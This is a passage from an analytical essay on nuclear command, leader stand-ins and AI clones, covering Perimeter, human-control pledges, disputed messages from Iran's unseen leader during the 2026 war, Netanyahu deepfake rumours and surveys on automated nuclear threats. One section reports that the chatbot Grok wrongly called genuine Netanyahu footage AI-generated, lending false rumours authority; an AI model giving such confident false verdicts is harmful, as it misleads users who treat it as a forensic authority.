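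Genuine posts can prompt military moves too. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president with no launch authority, reminded Donald Trump on Telegram of Russia's "dead hand", the nickname of a system for retaliating after the leadership has died. The next day Trump announced on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. Whatever the submarines did, Moscow had to consider how to respond to an exchange that took place entirely outside the two countries' launch systems. If either man had been using a conversational clone, the other side would also have had to consider whether anyone meant what the clone posted.

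### Orders from a leader who is dead or cut off

Nuclear states have long prepared for a war in which their leader can't give orders. Their arrangements are the closest military equivalent to a stand-in, since each lets an order come from something other than the living leader.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes the same letter of instructions by hand four times, one for a safe aboard each of the country's missile submarines. The commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that both the prime minister and the prime minister's chosen deputy are dead. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The options are reportedly to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces or to let the commander decide. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters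 unread.

A letter of last resort works like a scripted avatar. The prime minister personally chose every word, so its authority is beyond doubt, but the prime minister may have written it years ago, without knowing who would attack or why. Suppose the navy also put a conversational clone of the prime minister in the safe. The commander could tell it that the attack seemed to have come from an unexpected country and ask whether to retaliate anyway. The clone would answer fluently, and might even give the answer the prime minister would have given, but the prime minister would not have made the decision. A letter that openly leaves the decision to the commander seems better, because a living person who knows the situation then takes responsibility for it.

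*Delegation* gives that responsibility to commanders from the start. Early in the Cold War, the United States had poor warning systems and no quick way to get orders to its forces. In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised air-defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 he had approved instructions allowing certain commanders to respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time.

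In these cases the president set the conditions in advance and the commander judged whether they applied. A commander can respond to a new situation at least as well as a clone can, and he acts under his own name, so nobody would mistake his decision for the president's. The danger was how much he could decide. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate facing a large Soviet operation and unable to reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust" by himself. Later presidents gradually withdrew these powers as communications improved. The last formal power, which let the head of North American air defence use small nuclear weapons under strict conditions, appears to have ended in 1992.

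Another set of American orders, code-named Furtherance, left far less to judgement. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The orders stood from 1957 to 1968. By the end of that period they were still authentic but, like last year's signed statement, out of date. The Soviet Union and China had become bitter rivals, and their troops fought each other on the border in 1969, so carrying out the orders might have killed millions of Chinese people over an attack that China opposed. At a meeting in October 1968, every adviser present urged Lyndon Johnson to revise the orders, and he did. One change required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

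The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the "dead hand" of Medvedev's post, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from retired Soviet officers and designers, many of whom spoke to the journalist David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand*. In their account it works roughly like this:

1. During a crisis, the leadership or the general staff switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
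3. The system checks whether its links to the general staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decide to go ahead, they launch special rockets that fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In a test in November 1984, a command rocket launched from one range triggered the launch of a missile at another range. Hoffman reports that the designers also considered a version with no humans in the bunker and that the leadership rejected it. The system is therefore less automatic than its nickname suggests. But the officers would have little information beyond the sensor readings, and their training would push them to launch.

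Leaders and designers fixed the content of Perimeter's order long before any war, and the officers can only send it or withhold it. They can't offer a ceasefire or spare a country that wasn't involved. A conversational clone could promise either, which makes it more flexible but also more dangerous, because it might offer something no surviving official wanted.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning of an attack could switch the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the warning proved true. This is a good argument, but it works only if the leader trusts the system, and a frightened one might not. Perimeter also could do little to deter the Americans in its early years, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that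 it was still in service.

### What governments have promised about human control

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. Matching accounts from two rival governments are good evidence of what the leaders agreed, much as they were for Ihlen's promise. But Shanahan notes that the agreement isn't binding.

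France, Britain and the United States had gone further in a written commitment in 2022, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Taken literally, "informing" would cover an AI-written summary of an enemy leader's speech that an aide hands to the president, but the commitment doesn't mention AI. The State Department put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version leaves out nuclear weapons.

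In the defence act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), the U.S. Congress declared its own policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities" or the principle that humans must act to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The first part protects the code-matching described above. The second concerns what happens after the president has decided, so it would not stop a president who read out the code on his card because an AI system had recommended a strike. The section sets no penalty.

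All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have made some commitment to human control of nuclear weapons use, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The wording varies, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found little clarity about what governments mean by terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball complained that there were still no agreed definitions or ways to hold anyone to account. He also warned that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, in which case a human decision may amount to approving an item on a list.

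Diplomacy picked up somewhat in the autumn of 2026. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but vaguer, because being involved in a decision is less than controlling it. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Also in November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for agreements that would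 turn the principle into working safeguards.

These commitments concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, the information behind it or the orders that carry it out, but not a government's public statements about using them. A president could keep the card himself while his official clone threatened a neighbour with nuclear attack, and he would not break any of these commitments. Researchers have begun to test by experiment whether anyone would believe such a threat.

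A promise about statements would be fairly easy to draft. Each leader could promise that no AI system will ever speak about nuclear use in his name, and each side could ask over the hotline about any clip that seemed to break that promise. This wouldn't stop forgers, but if the other side trusted the promise, it could presume that any synthetic nuclear threat was a forgery or a malfunction, as with the pope's refusal to have an avatar.

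## Statements by an unseen leader and a doubted one in the 2026 Iran war

In March 2026, during their war, Iran and Israel had opposite problems showing who was speaking for them. Iran issued threats in the name of a new supreme leader whom the public had not seen or heard since his appointment. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared on camera repeatedly, but many people online insisted that he was dead and the footage was made with AI.

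### The message of 12 March

The war began on 28 February, when American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. About a week later, a council of clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The supreme leader commands the armed forces and has the final say on foreign policy, so other governments pay more attention to his words than to the president's. They had very little earlier material to compare Mojtaba's statements with. According to Ynet's *Errors in Mojtaba Khamenei’s first message dictated by IRGC raise questions*, he had never given a public speech, and the only video message attributed to him was one from 2025 suspending his seminary classes.

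The first statement in his name as leader came on 12 March. A presenter read it on state television while the screen showed a photograph of him. It called for Iran to keep using the "lever of blocking the Strait of Hormuz", through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply normally passes. MPR News' *Iran issues statement purported to be from new leader* quotes that English wording from Tasnim, a news agency run by the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful military force separate from the regular army.

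The text also urged Gulf states to close the American bases on their soil and mentioned studies of new fronts where the enemy was vulnerable. Kyiv Post picked out two personal details. Khamenei had supposedly learned of his appointment from state television and seen his father's body with one fist still clenched. Such details make a statement sound like the work of the man named on it, but outsiders could not check them, and anyone drafting in his name could have added them.

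### Three anonymous accounts of the author

Ynet's article, from the news agency The Media Line, relied on a "knowledgeable source in Tehran", who said that the Guards had drafted the message and that someone then rewrote it in Khamenei's style. The article cited typing errors, clerical language and the use of the Islamic lunar calendar, whereas his father had always used Iran's official solar one. These features would fit a seminary teacher writing for himself, but a competent imitator would copy them too, so the style can't show whether the source's account is true.

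Four days later, La Sicilia's *Who wrote the first message of Mojtaba Khamenei?* (2026) relayed a different account from the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Jarida. A source close to Iran's reformists said that Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had written the message without Khamenei's knowledge. The source named Larijani because the message matched several of his earlier statements. Al-Jarida had also reported that Khamenei was secretly in Moscow for surgery. Larijani died in an American and Israeli strike on 17 March, but messages in Khamenei's name kept coming, including one about Larijani's death, so Larijani can't have written them all.

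In July the Saudi broadcaster Al Hadath quoted an Israeli defence source as saying that Ahmad Vahidi and other senior Guards officers drafted the statements and that Khamenei had left Iran. Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) repeats this claim.

These accounts disagree about who wrote the message, and the Israeli source served a country at war with Iran. They agree that someone other than Khamenei wrote it, which would be unremarkable because most leaders have speechwriters. It would matter much more if Khamenei had not approved the message. Only Al-Jarida's source said outright that he had not, and that account is probably the weakest of the three.

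Iranian state media issued the message as the supreme leader's, and Iranian officials still treat such messages as his. Nobody outside a small circle knows whether he wrote or approved them.

There is no evidence that AI produced the statements. None of the three accounts mentions a language model, and a television presenter read out the first message. The typing errors are weak evidence of a human typist, since language models seldom misspell words. The Iranian leader's case is still useful for judging AI stand-ins, because a conversational clone would similarly give foreign governments official words with no visible sign that the leader had decided on them.

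### Edited photographs and a forged video

Some of the pictures were altered with AI. Within days of the appointment, an X account in Khamenei's name displayed a portrait that Iranian media had also published widely. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist at the fact-checking unit BBC Verify, reported that SynthID, Google's detector for the hidden watermark its AI tools leave in images, had found signs that those tools were used to edit the portrait. He also found what appeared to be the original, a photograph of Khamenei at a pro-government rally several years earlier. NDTV's headline, *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports*, overstates his finding, which was that a photograph of a real man had been altered.

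Any press office might cut a crowd out of a portrait, but this edit also removed the surroundings that could have helped viewers date the picture, at a time when Iran had released no recent image of its leader.

NDTV added that the account's metadata placed it in the Netherlands. The account could be run by an impostor, or by an official using a foreign connection because Iran blocks X. Ynet reported that Khamenei's office had told supporters to follow his accounts on X, Instagram and Telegram, which makes it more likely that an official runs the account.

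In July CBC's *Fact check* (2026) found from a watermark that someone had used Google's AI to edit or generate another photograph of him circulating in Iranian media. Such a watermark is good evidence of AI use, but its absence shows very little because a forger can use a tool that doesn't add one.

The later messages were no easier to attribute than the first. One around the Persian New Year in March was a voice-over that wasn't in Khamenei's voice. During Larijani's funeral, a post on Khamenei's Telegram channel threatened that the killers "will soon have to pay". NDTV's *Mojataba Khamenei's Cardboard Cutout Video Viral Amid His Public Absence* also describes an AI-generated video of supporters cheering a cardboard cutout of him, which earned him the nickname "cardboard ayatollah".

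On 7 April a post on X announced that Iran had published a video of Khamenei entering a military operations room. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, searched for the release and found no sign that any official account or state outlet had published it. A detection tool from the company Hive rated the video 71.1 percent likely to be AI-generated. The failed search is better evidence than that score, which leaves plenty of room for error, because Iranian state media would very likely have publicized the first footage of their leader at work.

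### Old footage in August

By July, even the written messages had become an unreliable sign that Khamenei was alive. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported for Reuters, in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, that he did not attend his father's main funeral ceremonies or send a written message.

On 8 August the semi-official news agency Mehr posted a clip, less than 15 seconds long, of Mojtaba Khamenei talking to several men. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) noted that Mehr gave neither a date nor a place. By 10 August, Akça's *Mücteba Hamaney’in görüntüleri diye servis edilmişti gerçek ise kısa sürede ortaya çıktı* (2026) had reported that the clip showed a religious class from before March 2026. According to Kunitsyna, an Iranian source had also told TASS that the recording was made before he became leader.

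An AI detector would have correctly identified this clip as real footage, but that would not have helped. People wanted to know whether Khamenei was alive and able to work in August, and a recording from before the war can't show that.

Later in the month the Fars news agency released more footage. Webindia123's *Iranian media releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026), citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, described it as archival. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* reports that a deputy head of the Basij, a paramilitary organisation, had already promised footage of Khamenei in the streets and with commanders, which he predicted would "bring disgrace upon the enemies". As of 6 December, Khamenei had still not appeared in public or given a video address.

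### The foreign minister who has not met him

Much of the public evidence that Khamenei governs comes from officials who report meeting him. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in May that he had met Khamenei in person, according to Euronews' *Iran's president says he met Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei amid persistent health rumours*, and state media reported another meeting in late July. On 21 July Pezeshkian said that contact was "increasing day by day", but in early August he called it "very difficult". In October the judiciary announced that its chief had met Khamenei, without giving a date, a place or any pictures.

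Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has been more candid. In July he said he had never met Khamenei or communicated with him directly, "Only indirectly, from what I've heard from others", as JNS's *Iran FM says he has never met new supreme leader Mojtaba Khamenei* reported. The admission is believable because it embarrasses him. At the Doha Forum on 5 December he said the lack of direct contact was "still the case, but it doesn't matter", because Khamenei was fully in control and Iran rested on institutions rather than individuals. He said Khamenei was absent for security reasons.

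Khamenei is probably alive. The strongest evidence comes from his enemies, who have good intelligence services and would gain from announcing his death. Donald Trump said in August that he didn't think Khamenei was dead, only "very seriously wounded". Perry (2026) reports in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* that Israeli officials also said he had survived with bad wounds.

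How much Khamenei decides is far less clear. Perry's article cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who think the Guards may dominate key decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, read Araghchi's remarks as a sign that Khamenei had played only a limited role for months. But Stephen N R reported in *Iran's invisible leader* that American officials had described Khamenei in June as shaping Iran's course.

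Some of his statements have appeared in handwriting attributed to him. A handwritten note is somewhat better evidence that he wrote it than a typed one, since experts could compare it with pages he wrote before the war. Even a perfect match would not show who composed the text or whether he wrote it freely. If the note mentioned a recent event, that would show that he or a skilled forger wrote it after that event.

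### How Washington, Israel and oil traders treated the messages

Washington attributed the first message to Khamenei but treated its written format as a sign of weakness. "He put out a statement yesterday. A weak one, actually," the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said on 13 March, as reported in KSL's *Iran's new supreme leader wounded, likely disfigured, Hegseth says*. He noted that Iran had plenty of cameras and voice recorders, asked why it had used neither, and answered that Khamenei was injured, frightened and short of legitimacy. Injury is a reasonable guess, but a man whose relatives have just died in an air strike also has good reason to keep a film crew away from his hiding place.

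By June the United States was relying on these messages to make peace. On the 18th Khamenei's Telegram channel published a written statement about a memorandum of understanding between the two countries. According to Axios' *Iran's supreme leader says he authorized deal, direct talks with U.S* (2026), Iranian negotiators had been waiting for his public "green light" before flying to Switzerland for talks. The statement said he had opposed signing the memorandum but authorised it after Pezeshkian promised to safeguard Iran's rights and took responsibility for doing so. It added that talking to the Americans would not mean accepting their position.

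The message of 18 June is easier to trust than the Hormuz threat because it describes dealings with Pezeshkian, who appears in public and could contradict it. But he supported the deal and had little reason to deny that Khamenei had approved it. The Israeli analyst Raz Zimmt told Axios that Khamenei seemed to be keeping enough distance to blame Pezeshkian if the talks failed. A shrewd ghostwriter would protect Khamenei in the same way, so this distance does not establish that he wrote the message himself.

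The Americans did not need to settle who had written the message before talking to Iran, because Araghchi, as foreign minister, could commit the country under international law even if he had never met its leader. The messages mattered in practice because they could affect whether the Guards and other opponents of a deal inside Iran would go along with it.

Trump had shown interest in a more direct check, a meeting with Khamenei. When asked in June whether he would like one, he said yes and that they would probably meet at some point. Araghchi replied that people should "live in the real world", according to Arab News' *Iran dismisses idea of Trump meeting supreme leader*.

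Israeli officials briefed reporters anonymously, and their accounts changed. One told NPR in March that Khamenei had light injuries. The July source said he was abroad and other people were writing his statements. By August, officials were saying he had survived but was badly wounded. Israel's information may simply have changed. Some of the briefings may also have been meant to weaken the new leader, but readers couldn't tell which ones.

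Oil traders had less need to know who had written the Hormuz threat. AP's *Brent crude oil tops $100 a barrel* (2026) reported that Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose more than 9 percent early on 12 March because of attacks on ships near the strait, hours before the presenter read the message. Brent closed that day at $100.46 a barrel, up 9.2 percent, according to Oman Observer's *Brent crude closes above $100 a barrel, a first since 2022* (2026). Business Today's *Brent oil prices above $100 again* (2026) reported that the price went back above $100 "moments after" the message. The message may therefore have reversed a dip during the day, but it added almost nothing to the morning's gain.

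S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026) reported the threat as Khamenei's own vow. This simplification was harmless for traders. A Guards spokesperson had threatened ships the day before, and Iranian forces were attacking them. If the Guards did write the message, the threat came from the people best able to carry it out.

### Netanyahu's sixth finger

On the same day as Khamenei's first message, Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the war began, by video. Rumours that he was dead had been growing for several days. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced them for PolitiFact. Some drew on the facts that two American envoys had cancelled a visit to Israel and that Netanyahu had missed a military cabinet meeting. Others relied on forgeries, such as a video of a man resembling him lying on rubble, in which one worker vanished. A fake screenshot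 from 13 March showed his office admitting that it was trying to "establish contact" with him.

People then noticed that in one blurry frame from the briefing, the bulge of his palm below the little finger looked like a sixth finger. Early AI image generators often drew hands badly, so this looked like proof that the video was synthetic and that he had something to hide. Fact-checkers soon showed that he had five fingers on each hand throughout the video.

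Anyone who searches a long video for an odd frame will probably find one. Ten minutes of video at 25 frames a second is 15,000 frames, and compression blurs many of them. The six-finger claim needed only one odd frame, and the thousands of frames with ordinary hands didn't spread online.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, made this worse. When users asked it about the briefing, it described six visible fingers as "a classic AI artifact". Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, found that this answer gave the rumour unearned authority after fact-checkers had already addressed it. Grok is a general chatbot and its answer was not a forensic test, but many users evidently treated it as one.

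On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem. He ordered coffee, joked about his death and held up both hands to show his fingers. Viewers objected that the coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok wrongly identified this video as a deepfake too. The next day he posted another video, in which he chatted with people outdoors. Viewers noticed that his ring disappeared in some frames, very probably because of video compression. Users on X labelled the genuine footage fake through Community Notes, the platform's system for attaching corrections to posts.

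### Mixed results from the detectors

Specialist detection tools did better than Grok, but they did not all agree. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound of the café video. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis of the videos. Three expert teams working with the human rights organisation WITNESS found no significant evidence of manipulation in the café video, although some of their tools flagged parts of it. The experts traced one of those warnings to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the phone's portrait mode explained the smooth skin and blurred background.

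Disagreement of this kind is normal when people run many tools on the same file. If each tool wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos and their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten tools all pass a genuine video is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one tool flags it as fake, which is enough for a determined sceptic. Real tools share some weaknesses, so the true figure would differ, but using more tools still gives doubters more chances to get a result they can cite.

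The experts helped because they examined the reasons for each warning instead of counting warnings, which takes time and skill. Chowdhury published the WITNESS teams' verdict on 20 March, five days after the café video appeared. The compressed copies most people see are also harder to analyse than the original file.

As with Khamenei's August clip, testing the video for AI could not show when Netanyahu had made it, so the date on the café's screen mattered.

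### What settled it for fact-checkers

Tuquero's most useful evidence came from outside Netanyahu's video. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit, and a design studio had posted a video of the café's interior in September 2025. The roof beams and a pair of shelves in the studio's video matched those in Netanyahu's. The Northwestern researchers also found that the date on the counter screen was in 2026, contrary to the rumour.

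The shelves show only that the video looks like the right café, and a forger could have copied the room from the studio's footage. The café's own pictures are stronger evidence because they came through a second channel, a business that would have had to join the deception. The date on the screen is evidence that the footage was recent. A sceptic would have to suppose that someone fabricated all of this consistently and that the staff kept quiet about it.

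On 17 March the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, appeared in a video with Netanyahu and said the president had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was okay. "Yes, I'm alive," Netanyahu replied. Huckabee represents Israel's closest ally, so he wouldn't convince everyone, but he could answer questions about the meeting afterwards, which a video can't do.

Live questions from reporters can provide the same sort of evidence if the reporters are in the room, since each can later confirm having asked a question and heard the answer. Questions over a video link are weaker evidence now that a conversational clone could answer them, but a clone would still have to fool journalists who know the leader.

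Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies wartime footage, told Chowdhury that he asks for more proof when a claim is less plausible. Calling an anonymous TikTok clip fake needs less support than calling a clip from a government's official account fake. This is sensible, although official accounts have lately lost some of that trust by posting synthetic clips.

Chowdhury concluded that Netanyahu's videos were not enough to prove that he was alive. They plainly convinced the fact-checkers, but not the people who kept posting about his death. It is unknown how many ordinary viewers remained unconvinced. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count would include jokes, questions and denials.

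### The liar's dividend

The Netanyahu rumours depended on people knowing that AI can make a convincing video. The same knowledge lets politicians benefit from calling a genuine recording fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured this benefit in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants saw reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented responses in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, apologised or stayed silent. The researchers assigned the responses at random and compared how much support the politician kept, so a difference too large to be chance was an effect of the response.

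They tested two ways a politician could dismiss a story as fake. He could stress that nobody knows what is true any more, which gives voters a reason to suspend judgement, or blame his opponents for the story, which gives loyal supporters a reason to rally round him.

Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarises experiments in which politicians who falsely claimed misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The claims worked on voters of different parties, but mainly against written reports and much less against video. In one of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the gain in support.

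Video may have lost this advantage since the researchers published their results online in February 2024, before the public had tools that could make realistic video in minutes. Netanyahu's experience does not establish this, because the experiments measured how a broad sample of Americans judged their own politicians. The loudest doubts about Netanyahu came from people who chose to post about him during a war, many of whom presumably wanted the rumour to be true. Finding out how much protection video still gives would require rerunning the experiments with current audiences.

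Netanyahu did not benefit from the doubt that fakes create in March 2026, because he was trying to get people to believe genuine footage. That doubt helped his enemies. On 15 March Iran's state news agency reported that the Guards had vowed to kill him if he was still alive, which kept the rumour that he was dead going with no downside for Iran. He could still benefit later if a damaging real clip of him appears, because he can point out that millions of people have already seen false claims about deepfakes of him.

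Khamenei's messages are even easier to disown because they are text. If the Hormuz threat became embarrassing, Iran could say that an official had written it without the leader's approval. Foreign governments would have no recording to challenge that explanation, and anonymous sources have already given three versions of it.

### Institutions without a face, and a face without belief

Khamenei's messages had institutional backing, although he did not appear in them. Netanyahu did appear in his videos, but many people refused to believe it was really him. Khamenei's messages were weaker evidence about the man himself but had at least as much effect. Tehran's negotiators waited for one of them before travelling, and ships' crews had good reason to take another seriously.

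A leader who appears on video can also be a poor guide to what a state will do. On 7 March, before Iran had a new supreme leader, Pezeshkian apologised in a video to neighbouring countries for Iran's missile and drone strikes on them. He said the council temporarily leading the country had approved a halt. According to Ynet, the Guards attacked Dubai less than an hour later, and the head of the judiciary denied there was any such decision. The video was genuine and the speaker's identity was clear, but the forces firing the missiles did not stop. The unseen leader's written threat five days later matched their conduct far better.

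Araghchi's argument that institutions matter more than individuals therefore has some force while a state is carrying out a policy its institutions agree on. The argument is weaker when they disagree, because only the leader can say which of them speaks for the country. Nobody can put that question to a leader who communicates through other people's readings of his texts, so each faction can claim to know what he thinks.

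A new video of Khamenei would no longer be enough to fix this. People would search it for odd fingers and vanishing rings, as they did with Netanyahu's, and with more justification after months of absence, edited portraits and old clips. A meeting would be better evidence, particularly with an envoy from a country not allied with Iran, who could ask him directly whether he had authorised the June talks.

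## Whether a machine's threat is believed and how it can escalate

Ships' crews could believe the Hormuz threat issued in Khamenei's name because Iranian forces were already attacking ships. Most threats come before any shooting, so the threatened government has to guess whether the other side would carry them out. It often has good reason to doubt this, since a war also hurts the country that starts it.

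### Why anyone believes a threat

A threat is easier to believe if the speaker would be penalized for dropping it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called this penalty *audience costs*. He modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down is penalized at home, and more heavily the longer the public confrontation has lasted. The leader with more to fear from a domestic audience is therefore less likely to back down, and Fearon expected this to make democracies' threats more credible.

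Suppose a president would suffer 4 points of political damage for quietly giving up a disputed reef and 10 for fighting over it. He would give it up. But if he first threatens war on television, backing down might do him another 8 points of damage. That brings the total for retreating to 12, so fighting is now less damaging. A neighbour that can work this out will believe the threat and probably leave the reef alone.

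Audience costs do less to make nuclear threats believable, because hardly any political embarrassment is worse than nuclear retaliation. Schelling had already described a threat that can work even when nobody would choose to carry it out, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a man in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", his companion won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the companion has a good reason to row, because the boat may tip over whether or not anyone wants it to.

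Schelling's extreme version is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner shows the enemy that the box will keep running until the enemy complies, and that he can't stop it. He never has to decide to go to war, so the threat doesn't depend on the enemy believing that he would.

Schelling also insisted that nobody can raise the risk of war "just by saying so". Someone has to do something that makes war more likely, which is a problem for an AI stand-in because it can only talk.

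### The trouble with a threat the president can disown

Now suppose the president's official conversational clone makes the threat about the reef. He can say the system malfunctioned, and if enough voters believe him, the audience cost might fall from 8 points to 4. He would then lose 8 points in total by retreating, and 10 by fighting. The neighbour can work this out too, so the threat deters it very little.

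The president could fix this by announcing in advance that he will stand by everything the clone says. Backing down would again carry a penalty of 12, so the clone's threats would deter. But the penalty would apply to every threat the clone made, including those nobody had decided to make. A journalist might provoke it into threatening war over the reef while the president was asleep, and by the time he woke, backing down would be worse for him than fighting.

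In this example, once the audience cost exceeds 6 points, the neighbour believes the threat and the president is trapped by it. So he can't have a clone whose threats the neighbour believes but he can easily drop.

If the leader read his clone's threat in the morning and repeated it himself, it would carry its full weight, but only because he had made it. If he said nothing for a week, the neighbour would have to guess whether he agreed with the clone, hadn't noticed the threat or was enjoying its effect.

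### Ambiguity as room to retreat

Leaders often want their threats to be easy to drop. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders thought it unwise to lock themselves in, so they warned of unspecified "grave consequences" and left loopholes. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing".

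Leaders need room to back down early in a crisis because neither government knows how much the other is willing to risk. If both commit themselves before finding out, they can end up in a war that neither wanted. On this view, a threat that a president can blame on software is useful because he can see how the other government reacts and still withdraw it.

Snyder and Borghard's findings weaken both sides of the dilemma. If voters seldom punish a bluff, audience costs add little credibility to the president's own threats, so the clone's threats are not much less credible than his, and he can drop an unwanted one with little political damage. But Snyder and Borghard found a few cases in which audience costs played a secondary part, and in those the public was already hawkish. A clone trained on a president's speeches is probably most likely to threaten the country he has spent years denouncing,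 and his supporters may be least willing to let him back down there.

A clone's threat may name the target and the hour but leave it unclear whether anyone in the government made it. When a minister warns of grave consequences, by contrast, everyone knows that the government has issued a warning, and only the response is vague.

Schelling thought that keeping an enemy guessing works badly if the enemy is only unsure what you would prefer to do, and better if events really might get out of your control. A leader's AI clone could create some of that risk indirectly, because each threat it posts slightly raises the chance that a nervous officer on the other side misreads a radar screen. A president might leave the clone running during a crisis for this reason, but he would not know how much risk he was adding.

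Being able to back down by blaming the software also helps only if the other side waits before responding. If a neighbouring country has already launched its bombers, the president may not be able to stop the escalation by disowning the threat a few hours later.

### Automated nuclear threats in three surveys

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but doesn't mention using nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should join in ignoring it.

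They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In the human-controlled version, people would decide whether to launch, while in the automated version an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

The first survey, in September 2023, randomly assigned each of 800 British participants to one version of the nuclear threat. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

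Participants who read the automated version put the chance of a launch 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled version, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Among those who read the automated version, 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the human-controlled version.

The automated version in this survey said that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which almost told participants that he could not change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that wording in a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

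The third survey, in October 2024, asked 117 members of the British Parliament to read both nuclear threats in random order. On average they put the chance of a launch at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the human-controlled threat and 39.1 percent after the automated one. Automation made almost no difference to these estimates, but the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations are plausible, but the difference in support was only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale.

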